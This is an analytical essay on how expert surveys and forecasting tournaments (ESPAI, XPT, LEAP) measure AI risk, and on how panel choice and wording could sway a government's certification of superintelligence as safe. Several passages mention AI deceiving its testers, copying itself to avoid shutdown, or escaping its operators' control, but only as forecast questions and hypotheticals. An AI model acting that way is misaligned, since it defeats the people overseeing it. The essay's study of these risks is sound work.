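The highest levels of agreement about AGI safety come from a hand-picked panel. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI chose sectors, then organisations within each sector, then experts within each organisation, and then added some individuals from elsewhere. They considered people's publications and professional roles, but also whether they would be available and willing to take part.

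Agreement was 98% on measures such as outside audits, and a majority of the panel supported 49 of the 50 proposed practices. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each practice and fewer than 5% disagreed. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement. An expert can agree that laboratories should commission audits without agreeing on who should carry them out or what should happen when a model fails one. The team also acknowledges that its list of experts probably favoured people its members already knew, and recommends adding people from other safety-critical industries, social scientists and less well-known researchers.

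The response rate was 55%, far higher than ESPAI's, so nonresponse is a smaller worry than the choice of the 92 people invited. The team set out to reach leading specialists in AGI governance, and the survey is good evidence that they supported these practices in 2023. It would be poor evidence about AI researchers in general, because a machine-learning professor who thought AGI was a fantasy was unlikely to be invited and might have seen no point in a chief risk officer at a company trying to build it.

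Organisers can also produce agreement by the way they draft a document. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) went through several rounds of comments from conference participants, including researchers at universities and AI companies and people from governments and civil society. Its purpose was to collect the points on which they broadly agreed. Such a document can show what people from rival institutions will endorse together, but drafters who look for common ground will leave out much of what divides the participants. It also can't show what share of AI researchers hold a given view.

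### Financial interest

Approval of a superintelligence could make some company researchers rich, and most would at least keep interesting jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that we should be sceptical of people who assess a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. In their own survey, researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. McClain and colleagues found a larger difference when they asked about the companies themselves. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies.

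Self-interest is only one possible explanation for that gap. Company staff may know about precautions that outsiders do not, and people who distrust the industry are less likely to join it. The gap also does not appear on every question. ESPAI's industry and academic respondents gave the same median estimate for extinction or a similar outcome.

Schuett and colleagues found that the 25 respondents from AGI laboratories supported the proposed safety practices more strongly than academics did, averaging 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. A simple theory of self-interest would predict the opposite. But the laboratory respondents were less supportive of some measures that could delay a product. They averaged 0.5 for notifying a government before releasing a powerful model, compared with 1.5 among academics, and were also less keen than other respondents on pausing development when a model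 shows dangerous capabilities. The samples were too small for these particular differences to be statistically significant, but the pattern would make sense if company staff sincerely favoured safety and also preferred to remain in charge of it.

None of these surveys had the power to approve anything, so their answers probably understate how much panellists' interests would affect a certifying study. Excluding company staff would remove this influence, but also many of the people who know the most advanced systems best. Only nine members of the Delphi panel in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, or 4%, worked for frontier AI companies. Safety specialists also have interests, because their funding and standing depend partly on other people taking the danger seriously. An authority could at least require every panellist to declare employment, shares and funding, and check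 whether the result changes without those who have the most to gain.

### Closeness and certainty

O'Donovan and colleagues cite the claim that people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed. The claim comes from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who had studied the guidance of nuclear missiles. MacKenzie (1998) explains in *The Certainty Trough* that trust in a technology does not simply rise with knowledge of it. The people who produce the technical knowledge are less certain because they have seen the awkward results and judgement calls behind it. People who are committed to the technology but did not produce the knowledge see only the finished result, and are the most certain. Uncertainty is high again among people who are alienated from the technology or opposed to it, so a graph of uncertainty against distance dips in the middle.

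If this pattern holds for AI, an authority should be wary of confident assurances from executives, investors and advisers who work near the research without doing it. It could also be wary of people who are confident of disaster but have never trained a model. O'Donovan and colleagues consider their results consistent with the claim, because the AI researchers they surveyed had a much wider range of hopes and fears than the public debate suggests. But researchers can have very different worries and still each be certain of their own. To test the claim properly, the team would have had to measure how certain each person was and compare researchers at different distances from the technology.

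Myanna Lahsen challenged MacKenzie's pattern after observing and interviewing climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they worked with. She found it hard to separate the producers of knowledge from its users, partly because people worked on the models at many sites. The modellers were also sometimes worse than some users at spotting the flaws in their own models, possibly because people who have spent years on a system can be too attached to it to see its faults.

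Nobody has worked on a superintelligence, so it is unclear which experts count as close to it. Company engineers are closest to current models, and alignment researchers are closest to the problem of controlling stronger ones. The sociological evidence therefore gives an authority reasons to ask how certain each expert is and why, but it doesn't provide a rule for choosing between these groups.

### How eligibility can decide the result

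Suppose that an authority will certify a superintelligence as safe if 80% of its panel accept that proposition. Among researchers who build AI, 95% accept it, and among safety specialists 40% do. Nobody changes their mind, and everybody answers honestly. If s is the share of specialists on the panel, overall agreement is

0.95 × (1 − s) + 0.40 × s = 0.95 − 0.55s.

| Specialists on the panel | Overall agreement | Is the 80% threshold met? |
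|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.5% | Yes |
| 25% | 81.3% | Yes |
| 30% | 78.5% | No |
| 50% | 67.5% | No |
| 75% | 53.8% | No |

Certification would fail once specialists made up just over 27% of the panel. On a panel of 300, it would succeed with 81 specialists and fail with 82. A panel drawn from general AI conferences would probably contain few specialists and approve the system, while one limited to people with years of work on AI risk would probably reject it, and the organisers of either panel could truthfully report its decision as expert opinion.

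Eligibility can change the result only when the threshold lies between the two groups' levels of agreement. The panel would fail a 97% threshold and pass a 35% threshold whatever its mix of the two groups. An authority could therefore calculate the result for every plausible mix before announcing anything. If some mixes passed and others failed, the announcement would mostly reflect the choice of panel.

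The makeup of the sample can also change the results of actual surveys. McClain and colleagues found that 56% of their experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, including 63% of the men and 36% of the women. If men and women had each answered the same way but been sampled in equal numbers, the overall figure would have been just under half. In Field's survey, academics leaned slightly towards the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, while safety researchers firmly rejected it. A sample of only these two groups would lean against that view if more than about 16% were safety researchers.

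### Testing what experts know

One remedy would be to admit only people who could show that they understood the subject. This would remove some arbitrary choices, because a company engineer, a sociologist and a campaigner could all qualify by passing the same test. But what the test covered could decide the result. In Field's survey, 35% of participants agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. If Field had accepted only the 23% who were familiar with scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, the figure would have been 15%.

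People who know more about oversight plausibly have better-informed views about it, which is a reason to screen respondents for knowledge of safety concepts. But worried people also have more reason to learn the vocabulary, so a test limited to those concepts might select for worry as well as knowledge. A test limited to machine learning could exclude some safety specialists. Field's participants rated their own familiarity with the ideas, and he did not check whether they could explain them.

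A fairer test would require people to explain the best arguments of those they disagree with and to show some knowledge of how current systems work. An informed sceptic could pass, because people can understand instrumental convergence without believing in it. The test would exclude confident people on both sides who had never looked at the other side's case. Both sides would still have to trust whoever wrote and marked it. Even a perfect test would measure knowledge of the debate, not the ability to make accurate predictions.

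### Reporting and requiring agreement by group

Organisers could avoid having to choose the right mix of groups by publishing a separate result for each. In the example above, readers would learn that 95% of builders and 40% of specialists accept the proposition, whatever the size of each group. They could then ask what the specialists knew or feared that the builders did not. Separate results are clearly better than a single figure and take little extra work, but an authority that has to make one decision would still need to know what to do when the groups disagree.

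Small groups also produce imprecise results. If eight out of ten specialists in a random sample agreed, the true level of agreement in their field could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Many people belong to more than one group. A safety researcher at an AI company is a specialist with a stake in the result, and may also help build the systems. Schuett and colleagues let respondents choose several sectors for this reason.

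An authority could go further and require 80% agreement within every group. Builders then couldn't outvote specialists, no matter how many of each took part. Miller's condition of social diversity also gives the rule some support, because people with different training and interests are less likely to make the same mistake. But every group would have a veto, including one whose members joined because they were worried. If safety researchers moved to other work once they were convinced the problem was solved, those who remained might never reach 80%, however good the evidence became.

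The rule would also make failure by chance more likely. Suppose 85% of the people in each of five groups agree, and the authority polls 20 people at random from each group. Each sample has about an 83% chance of reaching the 80% threshold, but the chance that all five do is only about 39%. A single random sample of 100 people from the same groups would pass about 93% of the time. Larger samples would reduce this problem, but there may not be many more qualified specialists to ask.

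People would then argue about how to group the experts instead of who is eligible. Opponents of certification could ask for a separate group of researchers who study deceptive AI, and supporters could ask to merge all safety specialists with the rest of computer science. The authority could reduce this manoeuvring by fixing the groups before polling them, although people who follow the field would already have a fair idea of how each group would vote.

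## How question wording changes the answers

After an authority has chosen its experts, it still has to write the question, and small changes to a question can greatly affect the answers. Survey researchers call it a framing effect when the answers change because of the question's wording or format rather than its subject. If random subsets of respondents see different versions, as in ESPAI, a large gap between their answers almost certainly comes from the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods, lists framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys on AI, along with anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen.

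### Giving a year or giving a probability

ESPAI respondents forecast dates in one of two formats. Half estimated how many years it would take until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Answers in either format are points on a curve of probability rising over time, and a person with consistent beliefs would produce the same curve in both. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first ESPAI, therefore calls the formats logically equivalent.

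Answers in the 2023 survey differed depending on whether respondents gave years or probabilities. The average curve for the 875 people who gave years reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, in about 2040. The curve for the 837 people who gave probabilities reached 50% after 34 years, in about 2057. The two halves of the sample therefore gave opposite answers, on average, about whether HLMI was more likely than not by 2043.

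Earlier rounds showed the same effect. In 2016 the organisers saw framing effects in all their prediction questions and in pilot studies, so they averaged the two formats and have combined them ever since. The well-known forecast of 2047 therefore combines two quite different forecasts. Averaging is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows which format works better, but a third format might have moved the average again.

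The two question formats gave forecasts 17 years apart, which is more than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. That movement still seems real, because when Grace and colleagues compared the two rounds using only people who gave years, the change was far too large to be chance. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. If the organisers keep the wording fixed, wording effects distort a comparison over time much less than they distort any single number.

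### All tasks and all occupations

ESPAI's forecast for all tasks (2047) is 69 years earlier than its forecast for all occupations (2116). The gap has exceeded 60 years in all three published rounds.

The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. In both versions, the organisers told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, and to consider what was feasible, not what people would adopt. So the trust a job involves, or a customer's preference for dealing with a person, should not explain the difference.

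Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the respondents who forecast tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who forecast occupations first gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an existing job that would be among the last to be automated. Computing and mathematical jobs were the most common answer, with 91 responses, ahead of jobs in the sciences with 77. Someone who has just picked the hardest job to automate may well give a late date for all jobs.

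If that is the explanation, the questions that come before a certifying question could matter as much as the question itself. Experts who had just rated a list of ways an AI system might deceive its testers would probably be less willing to call it safe than experts who had just rated a list of safeguards, even though both lists would be accurate.

### Four questions about extinction

Answers to ESPAI's questions about disaster varied less with wording. The table shows the 2023 answers to the three extinction questions and to the five-outcome question that everyone received.

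| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| HLMI has an extremely bad long-run outcome, e.g. human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

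The 100-year limit lowered the share who gave at least 10%, as expected, because an event is less likely within a century than over all time. The median for loss of control, however, was twice as high as the median for AI advances in general. This is inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Perhaps a named cause is easier to imagine than an unnamed one.

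The doubling makes the difference look larger than it is, because the median tends to jump between round numbers. The median was 5% when 47% of respondents said 10% or more, and 10% when 51% did. That four-point difference could easily be chance in samples of this size, but it was enough to double the median.

Grace takes the similarity of the four results as evidence that the median researcher really sees a risk of at least 5%. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she explains that the organisers ask about the same topic in several ways partly to check this. The results do rule out some effects of wording, such as the median depending on "human extinction" appearing next to "extremely bad". But all four questions asked for a percentage, so we cannot tell from their agreement how respondents would have answered in another format.

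### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute tried another format on members of the public in a side project to its 2022 tournament, the XPT. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) first reported the results. In the first stage, 912 college graduates estimated risks as percentages. Their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures were between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

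The institute then gave the same group a list of about ten events with their probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a tossed coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president of the United States. This time it asked for estimates in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The estimate for extinction from any cause had been 5%, or 1 in 20, so it fell by a factor of 750,000. A government that considered a 1% risk acceptable would have had to reject the risk estimated in percentages but could have accepted the risk estimated as odds.

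The institute changed the format and the examples at the same time, so the result does not show which mattered more. Ezra Karger, its research director, said in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that when his team removed the least likely events from the list, they found that several participants were simply choosing the lowest number available. These participants may have badly misjudged the size of the risk, or they may have been trying to say "very unlikely" in whatever terms the questionnaire provided. In the second case, neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million is a more exact measurement than "very unlikely".

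A fuller experiment would need at least four randomly assigned groups, one for each combination of percentages or odds, with or without the examples. It would also help to have some people answer in odds after seeing examples of common events, such as a die landing on five, to see whether odds still produce low answers.

### Why small probabilities come out too large, or too small

Some habits could push percentages up. Many people think of a percentage as a whole number from 0 to 100, and a careful person will avoid 0 because it means that the event is impossible. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* told respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates that 0% meant certainty that the event would never occur. Someone who thinks a risk is one in a million and wants to give a whole number must then answer 1%, which is ten thousand times too high.

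According to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events and avoid answers close to 0 or 1, and averaging many people's answers doesn't always remove this bias. One cause is the end-of-scale effect. If ten experts all believe that a risk is 0.1%, but two of them carelessly write 5%, the average rises to about 1.1%. Nobody can err as far in the other direction, because the scale stops at zero. The median stays at 0.1%, which is a good reason to prefer medians for small risks, though medians don't help if most people inflate their answers.

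Everyday words like "optimist" add to the confusion, because a person may use them while accepting a risk that many others would call an emergency. Karger recalled a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and, when pressed, put the probability that it would cause human extinction at perhaps 15%.

Anchoring can push answers in either direction, however. A percentage scale may keep them high, and a list that includes lightning deaths and future presidents may pull them down to one in millions. The lower figure came from the more elaborate procedure, but that alone is not a reason to treat it as the corrected one.

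### Whether experts would do the same

When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute had not tested the odds format on experts or superforecasters, and nobody appears to have published such a test since. Grace wrote in October 2025 that, as far as she knew, the effect had been observed only once. Defenders of ESPAI's percentages therefore have only indirect arguments, of varying strength.

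Grace argues that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% but who felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see why they would write 5%. She accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for much smaller estimates, but these hardly affect the median. Her argument about rounding is convincing, but it doesn't explain away the experiment. The college graduates' median for extinction from any cause was also 5%, and it still fell sharply when the format changed, so rounding up alone can't account for their first-stage answers.

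She also argues from the spread of the answers. Many ESPAI respondents gave 10%, and some gave 50% or more. It would be strange if people who wrote 5% meant a tiny number while those who wrote 10% meant roughly what they wrote, and equally strange if people who wrote 50% meant one in a million. This is stronger evidence that at least a substantial minority of researchers meant their high numbers.

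Grace also expects that if examples of rare events reliably lowered people's estimates, people who had thought hard about AI risk would give lower estimates, because they would have already come across such examples. In ESPAI, they gave somewhat higher estimates, although people who were already worried had more reason to think about the subject.

Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' knowledge of the subject and their quantitative education could make them less susceptible than the public to the question's wording. Experts who already had a firm view would also have less reason to take cues from the questionnaire. Both points are plausible, and the effect on experts is probably smaller, but even a much smaller effect could matter. If asking for odds lowered experts' estimates by a factor of only 100, a median of 5% would become 0.05%.

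Researchers can test which format is more accurate by asking about risks whose true size they know. Karger's examples were the chance that a given American dies of a bee or wasp sting, or that a falling fridge kills someone. His colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this kind, and results from the first few hundred people suggested that some formats do produce more accurate answers at low probabilities. Karger did not yet know whether the finding would hold up. If it does, a better format could help experts express a small probability they already have in mind, but it would not make up for what they don't know about superintelligence, which, unlike bee stings, has no records.

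### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

In 2025 the institute had a different wording problem in the first wave of LEAP, its standing panel. Forecasters read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress, but even the slow scenario was fairly ambitious. In it, AI could complete about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, book a week's family holiday, and produce a three-minute song as good as one from a major record label.

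Critics objected online in November 2025 that panellists could not choose anything slower than this scenario, and that labelling it "slow" suggested a great deal of progress was the least they should expect. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that panellists had to pick the scenario that best matched the state of AI, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower and the rapid scenario anything faster. The author said that more scenarios would have made a long survey longer, and that other LEAP questions dealt with a wider range of outcomes. The author also said that some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

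The reply is a fair defence of the design, but it shows that an answer of "slow" could convey little. Panellists would have chosen it whether they expected exactly what the scenario described or expected AI to stop improving altogether. The institute agreed that its summaries should include the words "best matching".

A more serious error was that the institute reported the panellists' predictions as the probability of each scenario. Panellists had predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress and 28% would choose slow progress, and the institute reported these as a 23% chance and a 28% chance.

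A panellist's forecast of how the panel will vote doesn't show an analyst how likely that panellist thinks each outcome is. For example, one panellist might be certain that progress by 2030 will be moderate but hard to judge, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another might think there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that every panellist will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that none will. Both expect, on average, 23% of the panel to vote for rapid progress, but the first gives rapid progress no chance.

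The institute asked this unusual question because nobody can measure objectively whether progress has been "rapid", but the organisers can count votes in 2030 and reward the panellists who predicted them best. The author at first defended reporting the answers as probabilities, arguing that a crowd's later judgement can stand in for the truth. By early December 2025 the institute had kept the figures but reworded both its report and its announcement, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

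The institute's willingness to correct the record counts in its favour, and the author said that LEAP includes framing tests whose results will follow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that questioning the same panel again may help separate real changes of mind from noise. It probably will, but it won't remove a framing effect, because the same wording can distort the answers in the same way each time.

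### Three versions of a certifying question

A government might prefer a third version, "is more likely than not to be", to the Statement's "will be" or the later petition's "can be", because it sounds more like something a scientist could judge. The same expert could honestly give different answers to the three.

Consider an engineer who thinks that a careful builder, with as much time as it needs, would have a 95% chance of making a superintelligence safe and controllable. A company in a race would have a 20% chance. The engineer puts the chance that a careful builder gets there first at 60%. The overall chance of success is then

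0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.65.

| Proposition | The engineer's answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence will be safe and controllable | No | A 35% chance of failure is too high for a plain "will" |
| Superintelligence can be safe and controllable | Yes | A careful builder would very probably succeed |
| Superintelligence is more likely than not to be safe and controllable | Yes | 65% is more than half |

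If the engineer came to think that a careful builder had only a 30% chance of being first, their estimate of the overall chance of success would drop to 42.5%, and their answer to the third version would change to no. That change would reflect an opinion about competition between companies, on which engineers have no special authority, even though the engineer's view of the technology stayed the same.

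Each version also has its own weakness. "Will" is ambiguous, because people often use it for whatever they consider the likeliest outcome ("it will rain tomorrow"), and an engineer who read it that way would answer yes at a 65% chance of success. "Can" sets a low bar, because an expert could agree while thinking that some method must exist but that nobody was close to finding it. "More likely than not" is precise but sets an alarmingly low standard. If 100 experts each saw a 51% chance of success, all would accept the proposition, and the government could announce a unanimous scientific consensus in favour of a system that each of them gave a 49% chance of failing.

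All three versions also combine two claims. An expert might expect a superintelligence to treat people well but doubt that anyone could switch it off, or the reverse. A single yes or no would not show which claim the expert rejected.

### What a usable version must fix

A question that experts could answer on the same understanding would have to settle at least five things:

- the outcome that counts as failure, such as a number of deaths or a permanent loss of the ability to shut the system down
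- the period, because a system might behave well for two years and not for twenty
- the builder, since a careful laboratory and a hurried one could get different results from the same method
- the safeguards, including who checks that the builder follows them
- the highest acceptable probability of failure.

Together, these might produce a draft like this: "Laboratory L deploys system S in 2031 under safety plan P, and outside inspectors confirm that it is following the plan. Do you accept that the chance of S killing more than a million people, or permanently escaping its operators' control, before 2041 is below 1 in 1,000?" The figures are placeholders. A government would have to choose them, because how much risk is acceptable is not a scientific question. Writing the limit into the proposition would keep experts' differing tolerance for risk out of their answers.

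Agreement on such an exact question would apply to only one system under one plan. The Statement seems to require confidence in superintelligence generally, so the authority might have to repeat the exercise for every new system. Some experts would also find the question impossible to answer. The organisers should let them say so and report how many do.

The organisers could catch many ambiguities by testing their questions first. ESPAI's team asks test participants to say aloud what they think each question means as they take the survey. If two experts in such a test interpreted "escaping its operators' control" differently, the question would need rewording. Vickers and colleagues got far more agreement at one institution by removing one phrase, and such interviews might have revealed the problem before the survey went out.

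Testing can't show that the final wording is neutral, so the authority should also use several versions. It could give the limit as 0.1% to some experts and as 1 in 1,000 to others, and vary whether experts first read about the safeguards or about how those safeguards might fail. If 93% accepted the proposition in one version and 85% in another, meeting a 90% threshold would depend on which version the authority had chosen, so it would be safer to require 90% in every version.

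Comparing several wordings is difficult when there are few specialists to survey. Dividing four versions among 300 people leaves 75 answers for each, and with agreement near 90%, a gap of eight points between two versions could easily be due to chance. The authority could instead give every expert more than one version, some weeks apart, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with the public. Each version would then have 300 answers, but experts who remembered their first answers might repeat them to be consistent.

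## Forecasting tournaments and standing panels

Unlike most surveys, a forecasting tournament can give participants time to argue with those who disagree and then revise their forecasts. If experts differed about AI risk only because they had not heard one another's reasons, their estimates should converge after a few months of debate.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and closed a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute usually puts the number of participants at 169, though its counts vary slightly between publications. They forecast risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, along with many smaller, nearer-term events. In the first of four stages, participants made forecasts on their own. They then worked in teams, and superforecasters and experts debated each other only in the later stages. Each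 team wrote up its main arguments for high and low estimates, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations.

Rewarding accuracy on distant questions was harder, because nobody can wait until 2100 to pay a forecaster. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, the proposal behind the tournament, proposed extending tournaments to such questions while keeping strict accountability for short-term accuracy. For dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict the other forecasters' answers and earn more for closer predictions. Someone who expects the others to be careful and well informed should do best by working out the truth and assuming that they will too. In an earlier randomised experiment, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring. But participants can also score well by knowing what their friends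 think. The XPT's superforecasters scored higher than its experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members had discussed forecasts for years.

The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. "Extinction" included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Many participants gave low figures because they thought even a hostile AI would find it extremely difficult to kill everyone, including the many people in remote places. The superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity was 2.13%, more than five times their figure for extinction. Their low extinction estimate therefore reflects the difficulty of killing everyone as well as any confidence in AI's safety.

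Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants re-estimated the risk, assuming that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. This reduced the ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' from about nine to six. Only about 20 experts answered these questions, so the ratios are rough.

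Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They would find this puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no outcome will embarrass them within their lifetimes. In support of this explanation, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

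Some participants blamed the format because they had to spread their attention over dozens of questions, much of the discussion took place in written comments, and people were tired by the time the two groups met. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also not a random sample of their fields, since 42% had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that treats AI risk as a priority. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction before, and that some of the "AI experts" might work on building robot arms.

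### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The institute tested these explanations in April and May 2023 with a smaller project that dealt only with AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 AI experts who were concerned about the technology. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned group. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

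| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (start of project) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (end of project) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several severe outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

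Much of the five-point fall in the concerned group's median had causes other than being persuaded by the sceptics. Of the six who lowered their estimates, three did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4. To close the remaining gap, from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe were coming as if it were not.

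Ignorance of the arguments probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's case well. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary found that the sceptics' account of the concerned participants' position left out its first point, that survival requires many things to go right.

The participants also looked for cruxes, here meaning questions that events would settle by 2030 and that would change somebody's estimate of the risk by 2100. For each crux, a participant estimated how likely a "yes" was, and what the risk would be after a "yes" and after a "no". If U is an existential catastrophe by 2100 and C is a "yes" to the crux, consistent answers must satisfy

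P(U) = P(C) · P(U | C) + (1 − P(C)) · P(U | not C).

In one of the project's illustrations, a concerned participant starts with a 25% estimate of the chance of catastrophe and finds a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". The estimate would fall to 6.2% after a "yes" and rise to 29.7% after a "no". The question provides only about 5% to 10% as much information as learning whether the catastrophe would happen. At least half of each group had a question at least this informative.

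One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. A "yes" would worry the sceptics, who put little trust in theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration, while a "no" would reassure the concerned group, because models would have advanced for years without showing these abilities. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

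The formula helps explain why the reduction is so small. A consistent forecaster's present estimate is already an average of the estimates they would hold after a "yes" and after a "no". Learning the answer to a crux can therefore narrow the gap between two forecasters, on average, only if they also disagree about how likely a "yes" is. The institute's summary makes a similar point informally, that people would already disagree less if one question could settle most of a large disagreement.

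The groups still disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed humans in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents.

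Readers of the summary argued about the concerned group's greater willingness to trust theories with several steps. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, while a sceptic can point out that nothing similar has happened before. Another agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the concerned group's failure to persuade good forecasters is a strong sign that its argument is too weak. This is a reasonable point, but the sceptics were chosen for their scepticism, so their resistance is weaker evidence than that of a random group of forecasters would be.

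The project's definition of an existential catastrophe leaves out some losses of control that the Statement's word "controllably" would cover. It included only human extinction or a collapse of the population or economy lasting at least a million years. An AI that permanently took control of a large and prosperous human population would not count. The median sceptic did not expect humans to stay in control, predicting that by 2450 AI would have as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. Many sceptics also found their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Although they gave the lowest estimates in the project, they might still have refused to call superintelligence safe.

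### How accurate the forecasters were by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a comparison group of educated members of the public, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

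Both did badly at forecasting AI progress. The table shows the average probability they gave to the actual outcomes. MATH consists of competition math problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
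| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were clearly more accurate on AI, giving each outcome between two and four times the probability that superforecasters gave it. They were less accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. In these examples, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters on both topics.

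Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat the trend rule.

### What the missing correlation means

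The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlation between accuracy and estimated risk was close to zero for every long-run risk. The most accurate forecasters were not systematically more or less worried about AI than the least accurate.

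This result is useful because it supports neither side's case for its own estimate. Superforecasters could have argued that good forecasters recognize unwarranted alarm, and experts that people who understand AI forecast it better and therefore fear it more. Nobody can yet cite the XPT's record to show that 0.38% is a better estimate than 3%.

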